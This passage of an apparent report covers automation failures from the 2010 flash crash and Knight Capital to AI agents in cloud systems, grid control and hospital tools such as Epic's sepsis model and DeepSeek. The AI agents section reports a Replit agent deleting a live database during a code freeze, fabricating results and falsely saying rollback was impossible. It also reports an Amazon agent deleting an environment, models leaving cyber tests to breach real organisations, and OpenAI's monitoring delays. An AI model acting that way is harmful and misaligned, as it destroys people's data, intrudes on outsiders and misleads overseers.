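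| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:45–3:00 | Some individual shares keep falling, a few to one cent |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell very quickly, and they try to hold little at any moment. When they had bought more than they wanted, they traded contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though there were few new buyers. The program aimed to sell 9% of the trading volume, so the 27,000 contracts these firms traded in 14 seconds would prompt about 2,400 more sales, 12 times what the firms had added to their holdings in that time. Other firms bought the cheap E-Minis and sold the matching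 shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

The five-second pause broke this loop. Some of the pressure to sell eased and buyers came back.

The fund's order cannot explain the crash by itself. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, while prices were rising. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The official account also came out before 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, with placing large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

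In a separate crisis affecting individual shares, pauses did harm. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell a share, had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Many market makers withdrew, leaving only token offers, at prices such as one cent or $100,000, which they post to meet a formal duty to quote a price.

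The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares, but other exchanges did not, so orders went to places with even fewer buyers. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-Mini trades, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-Mini resumed trading.

Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, were made at least 60% above or below that price. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled all these trades. The main indices ended the day about 3% down.

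### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote software so that its customers could take part. The software went into Knight's order router, which splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

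1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In 2012 Knight reused Power Peg's old "on" signal to activate the new software, intending to delete the old code.
4. In late July a technician installed the new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.

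When trading opened on 1 August, the signal switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. With no working counter, Power Peg kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of about $3.15 billion. It lost roughly $10 million for each minute the fault ran.

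Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error, starting about 90 minutes before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control connected that limit to the router. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the router, so engineers looked for the fault while it kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

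The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. NORAD had made much the same mistake in 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on its live screens. Knight fixed the 2011 error without considering whether its other systems could send bad orders. It later paid $12 million in what the SEC described as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

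### Why the same tests would not catch both

Better testing before release would probably have saved Knight Capital. Its new software worked on the seven servers where it was installed. The failure came from an unfinished installation and old code that nobody had retested.

In the flash crash, each program did roughly what its owner had designed it to do. The fund's program kept to its target share of trading volume, the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and the market makers' systems stopped when prices looked wrong. A firm could have tested any of these programs against records of past trading and found nothing wrong, because past prices do not react to new orders. To find the problem, the firm would have had to simulate a market that included other firms' programs, which firms keep secret.

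Knight bore most of the loss from its trades, but they also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones. The flash crash, by contrast, spread from one contract to thousands of stocks because their markets were tightly coupled. It is a better example of a destabilising outcome, although the worst was over in minutes.

Neither failure involved rivalry between states. Knight's deadline came from a stock exchange, and a broker that missed the opening day risked losing customers to brokers that were ready. The deadline may have contributed to the failure, but this is an inference, because the SEC did not find that anyone told the technician to hurry. High-frequency traders compete on speed, and a firm that had a person approve every trade would be too slow to compete. Such firms face the same temptation as the companies in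 Fudenberg and Koh's race model, which earn lower profits if they fall behind.

### What trading halts can and cannot do

The flash crash was not broad enough to trigger the market-wide halts of the time, so regulators changed the rules. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes after a sharp price move, as the SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* explains. But these pauses came after a trade at a bad price, so a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a share. In 2012, regulators approved a replacement that prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

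Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. According to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, the thresholds are now one-day falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, replacing falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% halts it until the next day. At its lowest point on 6 May 2010, the market was down about 9%, which would now trigger a halt.

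A trading halt works partly because it applies to everyone. When single firms or one exchange stopped on their own in 2010, trading continued elsewhere with fewer buyers. But a halt also prevents investors with good reasons to sell from selling, and it does so whether prices fell because of a computer error or bad news.

A halt based on the whole index would not have helped much against Knight's error either. Knight bought some shares and sold others in nearly equal amounts, so the effects on an index would largely have cancelled out. To stop the orders, the firm needed a switch that could shut off its own router.

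### AI in trading, lending and banking

Financial firms have used machine learning for years, for example to detect fraud, assess borrowers and forecast prices. They have been slower to rely on generative AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found "apparently limited use for critical functions" in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). But the evidence has a large gap. The FSB's survey of its members drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and only a few respondents collected any information on whether AI was making markets move together.

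Firms seem to be growing less cautious. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says that risks will probably increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms intend to use more advanced AI. The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

The Bank had maintained for years that existing rules could deal with AI, but in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that involving a person in every action was unlikely to be realistic (Seers, 2026). The Bank is considering market-wide circuit breakers or "kill switches" for faulty AI, and arrangements for one bank to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. In November, its Financial Policy Committee again examined what might happen if many agents respond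 to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

A kill switch for faulty trading agents could act before prices had moved far, which an ordinary trading halt cannot do, but somebody would have to identify the faulty agents within seconds. If many market makers used the same model, switching it off would also remove many buyers at once, much as market makers' automatic pauses did in the 2010 flash crash.

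### Shared models and shared suppliers

Few banks can afford to build a large language model. The FSB says they must often either use a supplier's model or go without generative AI. The suppliers depend on a small number of chip makers and cloud companies, and the market for specialised chips is the most concentrated part of the chain. A bank can depend less on a supplier's service by downloading a model and running it on its own computers. This does less to reduce the risk of correlated failure, because banks that download the same model get the same faults.

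Banks' reliance on the same models can also cause harm in lending, where problems develop more slowly than in trading. Suppose each of five banks wrongly turns down 10% of reliable borrowers. If their errors are independent, a reliable borrower has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being turned down by all five. If they all use the same model and data, the chance is 1 in 10. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that common weaknesses of this kind could cut some households and businesses off from services. Lending has no equivalent of a trading halt, and a model that approved too many risky loans might not be detected until borrowers defaulted years later.

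In the Financial Stability Board's latest warning, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), its chair Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, treats cyberattacks as the most immediate concern. His letter to the G20's finance ministers points to "highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). An attacker who disabled one such supplier could disrupt many banks, even if their own AI was working properly.

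### Do AI traders follow the herd?

In a February 2025 speech, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk" (Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025). Research from within the Federal Reserve partly contradicts his warning.

In economics, herding means copying others instead of acting on one's own information. It can be rational for each investor and still lead them all to the wrong choice. Suppose every investor has a private tip about a share, each tip is right 70% of the time, and the price doesn't change. The first two investors buy. The third has a tip to sell, but the first two purchases suggest two tips to buy, which leaves a 70% chance that buying is right. The third investor therefore buys too, and so does everyone after that, whatever their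 own tips. If the share is bad, there is a 9% chance that the first two tips are both wrong and everyone buys.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, replaced people with language models in classic laboratory experiments on herding. The models made more rational decisions than people had, and relied mainly on their private information instead of following the market. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could mean fewer price bubbles.

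*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* also found exceptions. Models could be induced to herd, when herding was the best choice, by explicit instructions to maximise profit. A trading firm would presumably give its agents such instructions, so this version of the experiment may be closer to real use than the main one. The models had also picked up some human biases. Haoyang Liu, who discussed the paper at a Dallas Fed conference, noted that AI could in theory increase or reduce herding.

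Traders can also all make the same mistake without watching each other, which an experiment on copying is not designed to test. If 100 funds have independent tips that are each right 70% of the time, the chance that half or more of them are wrong is less than 1 in 10,000. If all 100 get their tip from one model that is right 70% of the time, they are all wrong together 30% of the time, even though each thinks it is acting on private information. So AI could reduce herding and still make markets less stable, depending on how many firms share a model and how much they vary its data and instructions.

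Breeden said that if AI agents respond in similar ways to the same triggers, they could "amplify volatility in stress", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* reported in April 2026 that the Bank has been simulating herding by AI agents. Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which it denied.

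### From flash crash to "flash war"

Paul Scharre and other defence analysts have used the flash crash to explain how a "flash war" might begin. For example, two armies might face each other across a border, each with automated drones and air defences. One side's drone swerves to avoid a collision, and the other side's system classifies the move as an attack and fires. The first side's system is programmed to destroy anything that fires, so it hits the air-defence battery, and the other side's system fires back. Each program works as its owner intended, but the fighting spreads before commanders on either side understand how it started.

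The comparison between trading firms and armies holds on one important point. An army can test its own system thoroughly and still not know how it will behave against an enemy's, because the enemy keeps its system's rules secret. Trading firms had the same problem in 2010, but their programs interacted every day, while rival armies' systems may not interact until a crisis.

A flash war between automated military systems would be harder to stop than a flash crash. In the 2010 crash, every E-Mini order passed through one exchange, which could halt trading for everyone at once. No institution can do the same for two armies. A commander can pause only their own side's automated systems, and may lose them to an enemy that keeps firing. The exchanges were also able to cancel 20,000 trades that evening, but a missile strike can't be undone. Finally, falling prices eventually attract buyers, whereas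 destroying an air-defence battery gives its owner a reason to retaliate.

In another respect the comparison exaggerates the danger. Computers can trade thousands of contracts in a second, but ships, troops and most aircraft need minutes or hours to reach a target, which gives people time to call off an attack. American officers had several minutes to check the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. The comparison fits best where machines already have to act in seconds, as in cyber operations and missile defence systems such as Patriot.

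## AI agents in live computer systems and critical infrastructure

An AI agent in a company's computer systems can often do whatever the employee who started it can do, including changing software and deleting records, whereas Knight Capital's faulty program could only buy and sell shares. In 2025 and 2026, agents deleted a company's live database, were involved in disruptions at Amazon, and broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Most of the known damage was small or reversible. No public investigation has traced a large failure of power, water or transport to AI.

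### When a system acts instead of advising

Unlike bad advice, an AI agent's error takes effect immediately, without a person having to act on it, so the possible damage depends heavily on the agent's permissions. Giving an agent the same permissions as its user is the easiest choice and lets it finish more jobs alone. Telling an agent not to use a permission is a much weaker safeguard than removing it, because language models usually, but not always, follow instructions, and a system that withholds the permission blocks the action every time.

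Some actions are much harder to undo than others. A user can reverse an edit to a document, but a deleted database is gone unless somebody kept a copy that the agent could not reach.

Agents also work faster than people can check them. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and one in 50,000 is destructive. It would take a destructive action every 25 days on average, and a person who spent a minute checking each action would need more than 33 hours a day. If only 20 of the daily actions are irreversible, checking those would take 20 minutes. This safeguard requires someone to identify the irreversible actions in advance, and the agent must be unable to skip the check.

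### The deleted database on Replit

Replit sells an online service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

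Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it evidently still had permission to delete the data. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also produced fake data and test results, and wrongly claimed that it was impossible to roll back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data, writes the software engineer Jack Vanlightly. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's own documentation, rollbacks covered databases.

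Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones so that an agent's experiments could not reach real data.

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent's statement that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment". The statement is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent's false claim that a rollback would not work mattered more, because a recoverable loss could have become permanent if Lemkin had believed it.

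### Amazon's coding agent

In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, use to manage their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Gizmodo reports that the interruption affected part of mainland China. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

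Kiro requests authorisation by default, and such changes normally need a second person's approval. But employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operator. In this case the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, and nobody required a second approval.

Amazon published a rebuttal acknowledging a limited disruption to one service in one region, but blamed the way an employee had set up access controls, GeekWire reports. A spokesperson called the event "brief" and the result of "user error", according to The Standard. Employees also described a second disruption, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon said this disruption had not affected any customer-facing AWS service. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", The Decoder reports.

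Amazon and its critics disagree less than they seem to. In the statements quoted in these reports, Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and its critics agree that the permissions were too broad. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, so the access controls were at fault. But an agent makes that fault more dangerous if it is more likely than an engineer to choose a drastic repair. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in defending it. The employees were anonymous, and some may have resented management's target for using the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes the target as 80% of staff using it every week.

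A much larger AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and disrupted services including ChatGPT, Snapchat and the payment app Venmo. Amazon blamed the outage on a bug in its automation software.

### Agents that left their test environments

To test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, AI companies have it attack a simulated network. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had left such a test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test so that it could measure their full capabilities.

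Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that in six of them, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, although Claude had been told that they were not. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed them.

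The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. The oldest continued its attack, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing their assigned task while mistakenly believing they were in a simulation. That reading is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance to power station operators, because a model could also mistake their real systems for simulated ones.

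*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts found four tests in which models had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, including some in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal.

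Here the tests caused harm, even though testing a model before release is the usual way to avoid premature deployment. A company testing a model with unknown abilities needs to be nearly as careful about the model's permissions as a company deploying it. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate both companies.

### OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest risk level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules.

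OpenAI also isolated its training systems more strictly and extended its monitoring to more training and tests. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The monitoring system was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take 360 actions in the hour these two steps allowed.

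A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then said it would end internet access during the training of its most advanced models (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is much faster than the August procedure for deciding whether to pause, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

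In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue training frontier AI. Ideally, these documents would provide the kind of assurance that aviation and nuclear power require, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to achieve.

The pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic race models, in which a competitor never gains by waiting, because OpenAI accepted delays while its rivals kept working. But both pauses were short and came after incidents.

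### How control systems differ from office software

Operational technology refers to the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and traffic signals. A fault in office software may lose data or stop work for a day, but a fault in operational technology can injure people or damage equipment that takes months to replace, and restoring a backup won't undo that harm.

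Control systems for critical infrastructure have strict time limits, since a correct command that arrives late may be useless or harmful. Many rely on old equipment that does not record data in standard formats, which makes it harder to train or connect an AI model. Engineers also can't experiment freely on a water plant while it is supplying a city.

In December 2025, nine cyber and security agencies from the United States and six allied countries published advice on using AI in such systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the US agency that co-wrote it, describes where operators typically use AI:

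| Part of the organisation | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|
| Controllers attached to equipment | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| Control rooms | Predictive models that warn of failing equipment |
| Site-wide supervision | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| Business offices | Language models and agents that analyse exported data and improve workflows |

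Direct control by language models therefore seems to be rare, but CISA gives no figures, and there appears to be no reliable public count. Some suppliers now build AI into their devices, so an operator could acquire it without deciding to.

Self-driving cars are the clearest exception in transport, because AI steers them directly. The Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's power cut worsened the disruption it caused.

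### How the Iberian grid collapsed in 32 seconds

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years. Official investigators attributed it to a combination of technical faults and did not name AI as a cause. The blackout shows how little time a human or automated controller may have. The times below are from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, except the last, which is from Digital Substation.

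| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | The grid loses 355 megawatts of generation in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | It loses another 727 megawatts in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | It loses 928 megawatts across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

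The problem was too much voltage. Many power plants help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth through a grid without doing useful work. Plants also disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. As in the flash crash, automatic self-protection made the wider problem worse.

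Spain allowed voltages close to the level at which plants disconnect, which left little room for error. Many wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants did not control voltage as well as they should have. Some plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. The grid's emergency system automatically disconnected customers, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Restoring supply took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

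Operators had 19 seconds between the first large loss of generation and the second, and after that the collapse was too fast for anyone to stop. At 12:32 they had connected only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. They had to switch the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time.

This is a good argument for more automation, but not necessarily for AI. A simple controller could connect a shunt reactor whenever the voltage rose above a fixed limit, and engineers could test it thoroughly. ENTSO-E (2026) says that operators can carry out its recommendations with existing technology.

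An AI controller might also have struggled because this was the first European blackout caused by high voltage. A model trained only on earlier European blackouts would have had no example of one, which is a severe distribution shift. AI could have been more useful earlier in the day, when operators would have had time to check a warning. The voltage had begun to vary noticeably at 10:30, two hours before the collapse.

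### What the cyber agencies advise

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. These models can generate false information. CISA also warns that connecting more actions through AI could make cascading failures more likely.

For AI in general, the agencies recommend that operators:

- first consider whether an established technology would do the job
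- test the system away from live equipment before using it
- send data out of the control network instead of giving AI permanent access to it
- limit AI's control of equipment when no person is involved
- make sure they can return to ordinary automation or manual control
- require suppliers to disclose built-in AI and let operators switch it off

They also want staff to keep practising manual operation, because people who take over only when AI fails have to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

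Human approval is useful for slow decisions, such as when to service a generator, but it would have been too slow to help in the last 13 seconds of the Iberian grid collapse. CISA acknowledges that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice, so it also recommends safety limits and automatic fallbacks. These safeguards have to work without the AI model, or a single fault could disable both.

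Even careful advice can overlook a way that AI might fail. In a fictional example from CISA, a company uses AI to predict generator breakdowns 30 days ahead. The only risk CISA mentions in the example is replacing equipment too early. But the model could also miss a coming breakdown, and maintenance staff who trusted it might have stopped the inspections that would have found the fault.

The guidance is voluntary. An operator that ignores it breaks no new rule, though existing safety laws still apply.

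### What has happened and what people fear

An AI agent has deleted a live database, and agents have entered other organisations' systems without permission. There is good evidence that Kiro played a part in the Amazon disruption, although Amazon denies that AI caused it. People fear that an AI agent could cause a national blackout or poison a water supply, but this has not happened. Of the incidents described here, the worst infrastructure failure came from problems with voltage control, and the worst cloud outage came from ordinary automation.

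The lack of a known disaster is only moderately reassuring. If AI rarely controls these systems directly, it has had few chances to fail. Investigators may also miss AI's part in an accident. If an agent works under an engineer's account, the records may attribute its commands only to the engineer. CISA recommends logging AI actions under a separate identity, which would make them easier to trace.

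Two developments could make the feared cases more likely. First, companies are extending agents to physical equipment. Anthropic, for example, has previewed a shared standard for agents that operate devices in research laboratories and factories. Second, attackers can use agents too, so an infrastructure operator that avoids AI could still face an AI-assisted attack. In the 2026 tests, models even entered the systems of real companies that no one had chosen as targets.

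Cost and convenience explain most of the adoption in these cases better than rivalry between states does. CISA lists efficiency, better decisions and lower costs among the reasons for using AI in infrastructure, and its fictional company hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Amazon wanted its staff to use a product it also sells. Competition between companies probably adds pressure, but neither the Replit deletion nor the Amazon disruption involved a government trying to keep up with a foreign rival.

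These motives are sometimes reasonable. A water company that uses software to predict pump failures can prevent outages that it would otherwise have. A tool that only reads data and recommends repairs offers much of this benefit without permission to operate the pumps. The case for giving AI direct control is strongest where people are too slow to respond, which also means that nobody could correct its mistakes in time.

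## AI in hospitals: the Epic sepsis model and DeepSeek in China

A grid failure is obvious within seconds, but a medical tool's errors can go unnoticed for years because it usually harms one patient at a time, and many of those patients were already very ill. Hospitals in the United States and China adopted AI widely before anyone outside the supplier had properly tested it. American hospitals installed a sepsis warning model from the records company Epic, and from February 2025 Chinese hospitals rushed to install language models from the company DeepSeek.

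### What the sepsis model was for

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that affects about 1.7 million American adults a year. Early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat also occur in many other conditions, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in deaths.

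Epic released the first version of its model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, a statistical formula turned the data in a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100. If the score reached a level the hospital had chosen, staff received an alert.

### What the Michigan researchers found

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They published the results as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

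The researchers first measured discrimination, which is how well the model separates patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 given in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

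With the alert threshold set at 6, the Epic sepsis model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, nearly one in five, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

Doctors had already recognised many of the sepsis cases that the model caught. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

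Doctors and nurses were still watching the patients, so they could diagnose sepsis even when the model missed it. But they might have assumed a patient was fine because no alert had appeared, or stopped paying attention to alerts because most were wrong. The researchers did not measure whether anyone died as a result.

### Why Epic's figures were better

Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A co-author of the study said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

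Much of the disagreement was about timing. The Michigan researchers ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, although doctors often order them because they suspect sepsis. If a score rises after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, it will look accurate in a later analysis, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who led a further study, suspected that the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicions in this way (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)).

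The model's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests, and the lowest is worse than chance (0.5). The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This is distribution shift between hospitals, and a hospital that relied on the supplier's figures could not know where in that range its own results would fall.

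### A better model, adopted the same way

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

| Measure | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, four health systems, 2023–25 |
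|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases that triggered an alert | 33% | 60% (level set by the researchers) |
| Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | 17% | 4% to 17% |
| Alerts that were correct | 12% | 13% to 26% |

The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Wong and colleagues also ran the old version on the same patients, and the new one performed better at every site. When the new version correctly detected sepsis, its first warning typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting it.

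Most alerts are still false because few patients have sepsis, just as most missile warnings are false because attacks are rare. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. The model would flag 25 of them, along with about 163 of the 959 without sepsis.

Hospitals also can't copy each other's settings. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital had to set its alert level at 14 and another at 37. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of the sepsis cases from the analysis, which makes the results look better than they are.

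By August 2025, six months before this first large independent test appeared, 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version four years after the Michigan study. The second version has turned out to be a real improvement, but most of the hospitals that bought it had to trust that it would be. Nobody yet knows whether it saves lives, because Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths.

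### DeepSeek reaches the wards

DeepSeek's model spread much faster than Epic's. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. The first hospital announced its DeepSeek installation on 10 February 2025, less than a month after the model's release, and 33 had done so within another month. By the end of June, 48 hospitals had 58 installations between them. Only two studies of how well DeepSeek handled clinical cases had appeared before April.

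Counts of Chinese hospitals using DeepSeek vary. The Wire China cites a figure of more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May 2025, while *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 820 hospitals. These are only about 2% of China's hospitals, but they include many of the largest and most respected.

Of the 58 installations, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment. Others drafted clinical notes or directed patients to the right department. Hospitals mentioned testing the system beforehand in 21 cases and gave results in 13, but none explained how they had tested it. They reported diagnostic accuracy of 90% to 100%, while published studies that compared DeepSeek with a known correct answer found 62% to 89%.

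Some hospitals may have run careful tests without publishing the results. But they had little time for such tests, and Jiang and colleagues believe that most hospitals did not run them.

### "Too fast, too soon"

In April 2025 Zeng, Qin and colleagues warned in the American medical journal *JAMA* that DeepSeek tended to produce "plausible but factually incorrect outputs", which could lead to "substantial clinical risk". According to The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025), they expected some clinicians to rely on it too much, while more careful ones would lose time checking its answers when patients needed quick decisions. They also worried about patients in poorly served areas, who could get AI advice on their phones but had no doctor to check it. Wong Tien Yin, an ophthalmologist and co-author who considers the technology essential for China, told The Wire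 China that accidents could destroy trust in medical AI and set it back by years.

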